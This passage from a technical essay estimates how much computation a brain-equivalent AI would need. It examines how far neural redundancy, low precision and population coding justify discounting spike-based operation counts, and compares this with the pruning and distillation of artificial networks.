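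A cortical neuron probably receives dense input from its neighbours and sparse input from further away. Suppose half of its 8,000 synapses come from 200 groups at a density of 20 per cent, and the other half from 4,000 groups at 1 per cent. Each variable then depends on 4,200 others, and the discount is 1.9, much closer to the 1 for sparse wiring than to the 20 for dense wiring. The sparse half accounts for 95 per cent of the digital operations. If a computer could ignore that half, the discount would rise to 40, but the group would lose half its input.

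Finding out which of these patterns is realistic requires knowing both what neurons respond to and which of them are connected. The MICrONS project measured both in the same piece of mouse visual cortex by recording the neurons' activity and then reconstructing their connections with electron microscopes. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) reports that neurons there are more likely to be connected if they respond to similar features. This is evidence against purely scattered wiring, because two neurons with the same preference should tend to receive input from the same groups.

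However, a preference for similar partners does not establish a large discount. In the example with two densities, the 200 densely connected groups could be the ones with the most similar responses, and the discount would still be 1.9. The relevant measurements are how many groups supply input to a group as a whole, including those that supply only a few synapses, and how much the group's activity would change without the weakest of them.

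That measurement is not yet possible. According to *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, the MICrONS project's overview, completing a reconstruction of this size requires extensive proofreading. An earlier study it describes mapped about 1,000 synapses by hand to find the connections among 29 neurons with known preferences. A group of 100 neurons with 8,000 synapses each would have 800,000 synapses. Many of the group's inputs would come from cells outside the reconstructed tissue, whose responses nobody had recorded.

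### Networks built from a few variables

Sorting neurons into separate groups is the simplest way to merge them, but neurons often respond to several variables at once. The Neural Engineering Framework, which Chris Eliasmith and Charles Anderson set out in a 2002 book, provides a more general method. *A Technical Overview of the Neural Engineering Framework* (Stewart, 2012) compares it to a compiler. The user specifies the neurons, the values they should represent and the functions they should compute, and the framework calculates the connection weights.

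Suppose one population of N neurons sends d variables to another population of the same size. Each receiving neuron has d encoding weights, which determine how strongly each variable drives it. Each sending neuron has d decoding weights, which it adds to running estimates of the variables every time it fires. In the framework, the decoding weights are the ones that make these estimates as accurate as possible. The weight of the synapse between two neurons is the sender's decoding weight times the receiver's encoding weight, summed over the d variables.

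A full table of synapses has N² weights, but it has low rank, meaning that it is the product of two much thinner tables that together hold 2Nd numbers. A computer can store the thin tables and send d numbers from one population to the other instead of simulating N² synapses.

In *The SpiNNaker 2 Processing Element Architecture for Hybrid Digital Neuromorphic Computing*, Höppner, Yan and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this on a newer version of the SpiNNaker chip, using 512 neurons to represent one variable. The full table for two such populations has 262,144 weights, while the two thin tables have 1,024 in total, 256 times fewer.

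The number of operations may not fall at all. Höppner and colleagues explain that the shortcut reduces the operations each spike causes from N to d, but adds Nd operations at every time step to encode the variables for the receiving neurons, whether or not any neuron has fired. The table shows operations per second between two populations of 512 neurons with one variable and 1,000 time steps a second, excluding the operations that update the neurons themselves.

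| Method | Neurons fire at 1 Hz | Neurons fire at 100 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate every synapse | 262,144 | 26 million |
| Keep the neurons but send one variable | 512,512 | 563,200 |
| Keep only the variable | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The shortcut reduces the count by a factor of 47 when neurons fire at 100 Hz, makes no difference at about 2 Hz, and almost doubles the count at 1 Hz. Models built with this framework often use fast-firing neurons. In an example from the documentation of Nengo, the software for building such models, the neurons' maximum rates are between 80 and 100 Hz. Savings measured in these models may therefore not carry over to the cortex, where neurons fire about once a second.

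Removing the neurons saves far more. Passing d variables through any linear calculation takes at most d² operations per refresh, so the discount is (N/d)² × r/f. For 100 neurons, one variable and the usual rates, the discount is 100, the same as for block wiring. If the same 100 neurons carry ten variables, the discount falls to 1. With this kind of wiring, an error in the number of neurons per variable is therefore squared in the discount.

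The practical savings are still large, and they did not require removing any neurons. *An efficient SpiNNaker implementation of the Neural Engineering Framework* reports that the thin tables reduce memory use by around 90 per cent. The framework's best-known product is Spaun, a brain model with 2.5 million neurons. Simulating one second of Spaun once took a large computer cluster 2.5 hours. In *Real time Spaun on SpiNNaker*, Mundy reduced the memory, computation and communication that the framework requires, and could then simulate a core part of Spaun with a twentieth of the processors. With further improvements, the whole model could run in real time, 9,000 times faster than before.

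Spaun's designers chose its variables in advance, so its low rank isn't evidence that the brain's wiring is low-rank too. A participant in the Nengo forum thread *How to use Gabor filters* notes that splitting the table also sacrifices some representational power, because a low-rank table cannot reproduce every possible pattern of connections.

In *The centrality of population-level factors to network computation*, DePasquale, Sussillo and colleagues (2023) trained spiking networks whose variables were less obvious. They call these variables factors, and each is a weighted sum of many neurons' spikes. For one network, they took 12 factors from recordings of 109 neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys turning a pedal by hand. They trained 800 simulated neurons to reproduce the factors and, through them, the monkeys' muscle activity.

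The network's connections had a trained component and a random one. The trained component had a rank of 12, one for each factor. The random component made the neurons fire irregularly, so a neuron's spikes differed greatly from one attempt to the next. The factors still stayed within about 2 per cent of their targets, because the irregularities were almost uncorrelated between neurons and largely averaged out.

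DePasquale and colleagues also took factors from simpler networks whose units have continuous firing rates instead of spikes. A spiking network of 1,200 neurons used 37 of these factors (about 32 neurons per factor) to produce muscle activity for reaching. Another, of 800 neurons, used nine (about 89 neurons per factor) to add up one stream of evidence while ignoring another. The second spiking network was less accurate than the simpler network it was based on, because small errors accumulate when a network adds up evidence over time.

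The pedalling network shows how widely the discount can vary even when the variables are known exactly. Its neurons fire about 12 times a second, so if each spike reaches all 800 neurons, the network needs 7.7 million operations per second. Keeping the neurons but sending only the 12 factors, refreshed 100 times a second, takes about 1.1 million, a discount of 7. If the next value of each factor were just a weighted sum of the current values, a computer could drop the neurons and use 14,400 operations per second, a discount of about 530. But the factors repeat a stable cycle and return to it after a disturbance, which requires a more complicated function than a weighted sum. The 800 neurons supply that function, so the discount for dropping them depends on how many operations a computer would need to calculate it.

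Low rank is not easy to recognise in real wiring either. DePasquale and colleagues trained a second version of the pedalling network in which each neuron was either excitatory or inhibitory and many connections were missing. The trained component no longer had low rank, but the network still produced the same 12 factors, with an error of 9 per cent instead of 2 per cent. A full wiring diagram might therefore seem to require thousands of variables when far fewer would be enough.

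On the other hand, the random component is a reason to be cautious about applying a large discount. It contributed nothing useful to pedalling, so a computer that only had to reproduce pedalling could omit it. But DePasquale and colleagues suggest that in a real brain such connections might serve other tasks. They trained one network both to pedal and to reach, and it used different factors for each task, although most of its neurons took part in both. A discount based on the factors for one task would be too large for a network that has to perform many tasks.

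### Byrnes's factor of 100

Steven Byrnes gives the most explicit discount of this kind in *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*. He starts from 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second and counts one FLOP for each. He then feels comfortable removing "maybe a factor of 100" for the difference between simulating neurons and understanding their function well enough to program it directly. He says he is not justifying this discount.

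He does offer the analogy of a laptop, which can multiply two numbers directly or, orders of magnitude more slowly, by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. In a December 2025 update, he gives the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console with a 3 MHz processor. A programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful emulator struggled to make it run at full speed on a 3,000 MHz computer. Less faithful emulators had played the same games on 25 MHz computers in the 1990s, so near-perfect accuracy took roughly 120 times the clock speed.

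That is close to Byrnes's factor, but other examples give very different results. Carlsmith's report describes a transistor-by-transistor simulation of the 6502, a microprocessor that originally ran at about 1 MHz. On a computer with a clock speed of about 1,000 MHz, the simulated chip ran at only 0.001 MHz, about a million times slower than the computer's own clock. The analogy suggests that copying a machine's parts can be wasteful, but it can't be used to calculate a factor for the brain.

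Like Carlsmith's example of the V100's transistors, these examples concern something other than redundancy. Byrnes's factor covers every simplification a programmer who understood the brain could make, and merging noisy neurons would be only one of them.

His suggestion that one unit could replace each minicolumn of about 100 neurons is more relevant. The count would then leave out the connections inside the minicolumn. If each neighbour makes at most one synapse onto a neuron, the neuron receives no more than 99 of its 1,000 to 10,000 inputs from its own minicolumn, so this change alone saves at most 10 per cent.

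The rest of the saving depends on the connections between minicolumns and on how many variables each minicolumn carries. With a firing rate of 1 Hz and a refresh rate of 100 Hz, saving a factor of 100 requires complete block wiring and only one variable per minicolumn. With shared wiring, the refresh rate would have to fall to 1 Hz. These conditions are demanding, especially because the neurons in a minicolumn lie in different layers of the cortex and probably do different jobs. A unit that replaced them might still take little computation to run, but only because a programmer had found a more efficient way to do all those jobs.

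Byrnes's main conclusion doesn't depend on the factor. He regards 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the top of his range before the reduction, as a very conservative upper limit for human-level AI. Applying the factor would lower the range to between 10¹¹ and 10¹² FLOP/s, so he uses the factor as a safety margin.

### Counting the same noise twice

Redundancy is only one of several reasons for lowering an operation count. Spikes often fail to release any neurotransmitter at a synapse, so it may seem unnecessary to count all of them. Neural signals are also imprecise, so a computer could represent them with fewer bits. Each adjustment may be reasonable on its own, but multiplying them can discount the estimate for the same noise more than once.

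Failed release is the simplest case. Suppose a group needs 200 neurons because half of its spikes fail, and 100 neurons with perfect synapses would be just as accurate. If each neuron has 1,000 synapses and fires once a second, the count is 200,000 operations per second. A digital variable with 1,000 inputs, refreshed ten times a second, needs 10,000, so the discount is 20. Halving the count for failed spikes before applying this discount would give 5,000, which is half of what the computer needs, because the digital variable already replaces all the spikes, including those that fail.

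A less obvious mistake is to multiply the full savings from redundancy and low precision. Assume for simplicity that the computation an operation requires is proportional to the number of bits in it. If a single neuron's signal is so noisy that one bit is enough, replacing 32-bit numbers with one-bit numbers reduces the computation by a factor of 32. Replacing 100 neurons with one variable, and 100 operations with one, reduces it by a factor of 100. Together these give a factor of 3,200, but they leave the variable with only one bit, which is too few because the group's combined signal is much more precise than any one neuron's. If the variable needs eight bits, as in the multiplications on the chip that Höppner and colleagues used, the lower precision gives only a factor of four, and the total reduction is a factor of 400.

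Low firing rates can lead to a similar error. If the average rate is 0.1 Hz instead of 1 Hz, the brain's operation count and the discount both fall by a factor of ten, because each digital operation replaces a tenth as many spikes. With 10¹⁴ synapses, complete block wiring and 100 refreshes a second, the digital version needs 10¹² operations per second at either firing rate. Someone who lowered the brain's operation count to 10¹³ per second and still divided by 100 would get 10¹¹, which is ten times too low.

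It is therefore safer to calculate directly how much computation the digital version needs, as MJf/N, than to start from a spike count and multiply it by discounts. The formula doesn't include the firing rate or the rate of failed release, so neither can be counted twice. It does require J, the number of other variables each variable depends on, which no one has measured in any brain.

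## What large populations do besides averaging

A computer that replaces 1,000 neurons with one number keeps the quantity they jointly represent, but loses anything else the neurons did. A program would need extra operations to do some of that other work, but it could skip the part that only solves problems specific to living cells.

### Responding to combinations of variables

Suppose a monkey has to press a lever when it sees a light or hears a tone, but not when both occur. This rule is called an exclusive-or. One neuron represents a, which is 1 when the light is on and 0 when it is off, and another represents b, which does the same for the tone. The cell that triggers the press reads them linearly, meaning it multiplies each signal by a weight, adds the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold.

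No pair of weights makes this cell follow the rule. It has to stay silent without light or tone, so the threshold can't be below zero. The light's weight must exceed the threshold on its own, and so must the tone's. Their sum then exceeds it too, and the monkey wrongly presses the lever when both occur. Adding a third neuron that fires only when both occur solves the problem. Its signal is ab, and giving it a weight of −2 makes the total a + b − 2ab, which is 1 when exactly one of the two occurs and 0 otherwise.

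The third neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity, meaning that no weighted sum of the two variables reproduces its response. Such neurons greatly increase the number of rules a linear readout can implement.

| Yes-or-no variables | Possible rules | Rules a linear readout can follow with one neuron per variable | Neurons needed for every rule, including those for combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 3 |
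| 3 | 256 | 104 | 7 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 15 |

The number of ways a linear readout can classify conditions grows exponentially with the dimensionality of the population's activity, as *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains.

*The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, by Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013), reported this kind of mixing in the prefrontal cortex. Monkeys had to remember two objects and their order in two versions of a task, with 24 conditions in total. Many neurons responded to combinations of these variables. The activity had nearly the highest dimensionality that 24 conditions allow, and this fell when the monkeys made mistakes. Stefano Fusi, Earl Miller and Rigotti argued in *Why neurons mix* (2016) that high-dimensional activity lets one population support many responses, each with a simple readout.

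A computer doesn't need a separate unit for every combination. The three neurons in the lever example depend on only two variables, so a program can store a and b and calculate ab with one multiplication when a rule requires it. But a count of variables alone would omit that multiplication. If a population supports thousands of rules, the program needs operations for each rule in use, and complicated rules may need many. A programmer who didn't know in advance which rules would matter might have to include a large set of combinations, much as designers of artificial networks do in the layers between input and output.

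Linear mixtures such as x + y and x − y would be easier to replace, because a program can undo them. But *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* reports that researchers have found only a little purely linear mixing in recordings.

Mixing may matter most in the middle of a calculation. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, monkeys judged whether two numbers were the same or different. A linear readout can't follow this rule either if each neuron responds to only one of the numbers. Prefrontal activity first represented the numbers along with details such as their order, then represented the decision in only a few dimensions, in a form that also worked for new pairs of numbers. A program that kept only the decision would still have to compare the numbers to reach it.

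Mixed selectivity can also protect against noise, a benefit that a computer would not need. Suppose four neurons represent the light and the tone with two spikes in total. In an unmixed code, one neuron fires once if the light is on, another fires once if it is off, and the other two do the same for the tone. Switching on the light changes two spike counts by one each. In a mixed code, each neuron fires twice for a different one of the four combinations, so switching on the light changes two counts by two each. If every neuron has the same amount of noise, this change is twice as large relative to the noise as in the unmixed code. It would take four times as many neurons to match this with the unmixed code.

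*Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* makes this argument in general, without assuming a linear readout. Mixed codes can make far fewer errors than unmixed codes that use the same number of spikes, but they need more neurons when there are many variables. For ten yes-or-no variables, a mixed code with one neuron per combination needs 1,024 neurons, while the unmixed code needs only 20.

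If artificial networks also mix signals, protection from noise can't be the only reason for mixing. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* describes a simulated network trained to judge either colour or motion, depending on a cue. About 22 per cent of its units responded to both the cue and the stimulus. Nobody had built those responses in, so they probably helped the network do the task.

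### Reacting within milliseconds

A population of neurons can promptly signal a change in its input even if each neuron fires only once a second, partly because the neurons' voltages are at different distances from the firing threshold. Suppose the voltages of 1,000 neurons are spread evenly over the 15 millivolts below the threshold, and a sudden input raises them all by half a millivolt. About 33 neurons fire almost at once, even though each neuron's membrane adds up its inputs slowly. A single neuron would respond immediately only about one time in 30. Wulfram Gerstner (2000) analysed such fast responses mathematically in *Population dynamics of spiking neurons*.

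Even a lasting change in firing rate is much easier to detect in a population. If 1,000 independent neurons go from 1 Hz to 10 Hz, the number of spikes expected in three milliseconds rises from 3 to 30. A cell that took 12 or more spikes to mean the higher rate would be wrong in fewer than one in 10,000 three-millisecond periods at either rate. One neuron would need three seconds to provide the same evidence.

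A digital variable can change as soon as the computer recalculates it, so the computer needs frequent updates rather than extra units to respond quickly. These updates may use up the computation saved by having fewer units, unless the computer recalculates the variable only when an input changes. The need for speed can therefore explain why a brain has many neurons for one variable, but it doesn't show that a computer could do their work with much less computation.

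### Representing uncertainty

An animal that hears a rustle in the grass benefits from knowing both where the sound came from and how uncertain that estimate is. Wei Ji Ma, Jeffrey Beck and colleagues (2006) proposed in *Bayesian inference with probabilistic population codes* that a population of neurons can represent both at once. Their theory relies on the variability of neurons' responses. A sound from the same location produces different spike counts each time, so any one set of counts is compatible with a range of locations, some more probable than others.

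In a simple case, the neurons fire independently with Poisson variability, and their tuning curves are evenly spaced bell shapes of width w. If all locations are equally likely beforehand, n spikes imply a bell-shaped probability distribution with

variance = w²/n

The population's estimate of a stimulus's location is the average of the neurons' preferred locations, weighted by their spike counts. If each neuron's tuning width is 20 degrees, 4 spikes leave an uncertainty of 10 degrees and 100 spikes leave 2 degrees.

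Combining two senses then takes only addition. Suppose one population produces 80 spikes centred on 10 degrees in response to what the animal sees, and another produces 20 spikes centred on 20 degrees in response to what it hears. A third population that adds the two sets of spikes, neuron by neuron, produces 100 spikes centred on 12 degrees. That is the best estimate from the two sources because it weights each sense by its reliability, which gives vision four times the weight of hearing.

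A computer could represent this distribution with two numbers, its centre and its variance, and combine the two senses in about five operations. The discount would still shrink, falling from 100 to 25 in the earlier example with linear calculations and a refresh rate of 100 Hz if the 100 neurons carry two variables instead of one. A distribution with several peaks needs more numbers, perhaps 100 if the computer stores a probability for each of 100 locations. The joint distribution of two such variables could take 10,000 numbers. Storing every combination of ten variables would take 10²⁰, which neither brains nor computers can do, so both would have to approximate.

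Brains may not represent uncertainty this way. In a rival theory, which József Fiser and colleagues reviewed in 2010, the activity at any moment represents one possible state of the world, and uncertainty appears as variation over time. Some of what looks like noise would then be part of the calculation, and a computer might have to generate random samples to replace it. Shared noise is also a problem for the theory Ma, Beck and colleagues proposed. With a width of 20 degrees, 10,000 spikes imply an uncertainty of 0.2 degrees, but if all the neurons receive a location that is typically off by one degree, the animal will be far too confident.

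### Learning and surviving the loss of cells

Extra neurons may help a brain learn a task even if it doesn't need them to perform the task afterwards. Suppose learning is easy if at least one neuron already responds to a useful combination of inputs, and each neuron has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so. A group of 1,000 neurons has a 63 per cent chance of containing such a neuron, and a group of 5,000 has a 99 per cent chance. Once the brain has found a useful neuron and strengthened its connections, it doesn't need the others for that task.

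Dhruva Raman, Adriana Perez Rotondo and Timothy O'Leary (2019) studied a more general form of this advantage in *Fundamental bounds on learning performance in neural circuits*. They showed that adding apparently redundant neurons and connections can make learning faster and more accurate. But every added synapse also brings noise. Beyond a certain size, which depends on the task, the noise outweighs the benefit and the network learns less well, so learning can justify only a limited surplus of neurons and connections.

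This reason for redundancy applies to computers too. A digital system that had to learn like a person might need the extra units, but one that only had to use what it had learned could drop many of them. A discount for redundancy could therefore be right only for running a trained system, not for training it.

Participants in the discussion under *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* disagree about how much large populations do besides averaging. One suggests that the brain's spare capacity lets it learn from less data. Steven Byrnes doubts that the brain would use thousands of times more parameters than it needs. If a network were so redundant that it could shrink by 99.9 per cent, he expects that a programmer could find a way to train the compressed version directly. He points out that some methods can calculate, without infinite memory, how an infinitely wide network learns.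 Another participant replies that the training time for such methods grows with the square of the number of examples. A million examples would require comparing a trillion pairs, so these methods save memory but need more operations.

Protection against cell death requires far fewer than 10,000 neurons per variable. Bente Pakkenberg and Hans Jørgen Gundersen (1997) estimated in *Neocortical neuron number in humans* that people have about 10 per cent fewer cortical neurons at 90 than at 20. If each variable depended on one neuron, a person would lose about a tenth of the variables over that time. If each had ten neurons, any one of which was enough, and the neurons died independently, only about one variable in ten billion would be lost. Protection against cell death might therefore explain groups of about ten neurons, but not 10,000. Larger groups might be needed if nearby cells usually die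 together, but then adding more neighbours would not help much. A computer can get similar protection by keeping a saved copy on another machine, which takes storage but hardly any operations per second.

### Artificial networks are redundant too

Engineers can shrink a trained artificial network by pruning it (removing connections or whole units) or by distillation (training a smaller network to imitate it). In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin (2019) removed 80 to 90 per cent or more of the connections from small image-recognition networks without making them less accurate. The remaining connections could learn the task by themselves if they were reset to the values they had before training. With new random values, they learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. The large network had apparently been useful because it contained many possible small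 networks, one of which happened to have good starting values.

Large language models can be harder to prune. In *Nemotron-H*, NVIDIA (2025) used pruning and distillation to reduce a model from 56 billion parameters to 47 billion. The smaller model was about as accurate and ran 20 per cent faster.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported much larger reductions, but with a loss of ability. The company DeepSeek trained smaller existing models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, its large reasoning model. The table shows how often R1 and four of the six distilled models answered correctly on the first attempt in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. A token is a word or part of a word.

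| Model | Parameters | Parameters used for each token | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 79.8% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 32 billion | 72.6% |
| Distilled, medium | 14 billion | 14 billion | 69.7% |
| Distilled, small | 7 billion | 7 billion | 55.5% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 28.9% |

The distilled model with 32 billion parameters has 21 times fewer parameters than R1, but it performs only about 14 per cent fewer operations per token, because R1 uses only a small part of its network for each token. Inferring the reduction in computation from the reduction in parameters would give an answer wrong by a factor of 18. An estimate of the brain's computing power risks the same mistake if it simply divides the number of operations by the ratio of neurons to variables.

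DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter model by trial and error, without examples from R1, and it answered only 47 per cent of the problems correctly. A network of that size could therefore hold the ability to solve many more of these problems, but it was much worse at acquiring that ability by itself.

Success at one task is also a poor guide to how many units a network can lose. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced a language model's calculations using its individual neurons and got descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into more interpretable parts. But a neuron that plays no part in one calculation may be essential to another. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* suggests that a network with too few neurons has to use each one for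 many concepts, which makes each neuron harder to use for any one concept.

### Whether to discount both sides

Suppose an estimate based on spikes through synapses gives 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, and an artificial network uses 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to perform the same tasks. The brain then appears to use ten times as much computation as the network. If researchers divide the brain's figure by 100 because its neurons are redundant, it appears to use a tenth as much. But if engineers could also cut the network's computation by a factor of ten without harming its performance, both systems would need 10¹³ FLOP/s. The brain looks more efficient only because the comparison excludes its redundant computation but counts the network's.

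This question came up in the LessWrong comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, a post about Jacob Cannell's claim that the brain is close to the practical limits of efficiency. Cannell estimates that the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ multiply-and-add operations per second. One commenter objected that many of these operations may contribute nothing. Engineers can prune and distil large artificial networks without changing their behaviour much, and the commenter expected that they could also "get rid of many neurons in the brain" with little or no effect on its computation.

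Cannell replied that he could say the same about a graduate student's first experiment with an artificial network. The network probably has neurons it doesn't need, and the graphics processor running it may spend most of its time multiplying by numbers at or near zero. People still count all its FLOPs, because nobody has an easy way to count only the useful ones. Cannell considers how well a system uses its operations a question about its software, separate from how many operations its hardware can perform.

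The commenter answered that the two kinds of hardware are not equivalent. A processor can add or multiply any numbers a programmer gives it, whereas a neuron performs a particular noisy function of its inputs, and nobody can reassign it at will. Cannell countered that brains rewire themselves by growing and shrinking synapses, but a synapse that changes over hours or days is much less flexible than a processor that can run a new program immediately. The commenter's objection therefore weakens the claim that the brain could perform 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, but it does not justify removing redundant operations from the brain's count while leaving them in the network's.

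Low precision raises the same problem. Another commenter in that discussion argued that if synapses are precise to only about four bits, a digital system with slightly more precision and fewer redundant synapses could greatly outperform the brain on the same power. Cannell pointed out that artificial networks have also moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and then 8-bit, and expected them to end up at about 4-bit. A discount for imprecise synapses would therefore also have to apply to many artificial networks.

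The participant who told Byrnes that compact circuits are often slow to run compared undiscounted counts. He put the whole brain at 10¹³ FLOP/s and its language areas at a tenth of that, which gives 3 × 10¹¹ FLOPs in 0.3 seconds. Using 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the whole brain gives 3 × 10¹². Two passes through GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, take about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOPs, which is between those two figures. He thinks the language areas resemble a much larger network that uses only a small part of itself at a time, and that their size lets them learn from perhaps a hundredth of the data. On that view, a programmer who removed the apparently spare synapses would save memory but might need far more training data.

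Byrnes agrees that the two are roughly comparable, though his count for GPT-3 is about ten times lower than his count for the language areas. He doubts that the brain uses a huge number of synapses to save operations, because the language areas would then have to hold a far more complicated model than GPT-3 does. The comparison can't show whether he is right, because it depends on the assumption that two passes through GPT-3 accomplish about as much as 0.3 seconds of human language processing.

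Discounting for redundancy in the brain but not in artificial networks is right if the question is how little computation could do everything the brain can. Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough, and Byrnes asks what a human-level system would need after years of work to make it efficient. Neither question requires the system to copy the brain's redundancy, and an artificial network's inefficiency doesn't affect either answer. But a forecast of when engineers will first build such a system has to allow for redundancy in the networks they use. If those networks need spare units to learn, as the brain may, the undiscounted count for the brain could be the better guide to their size.
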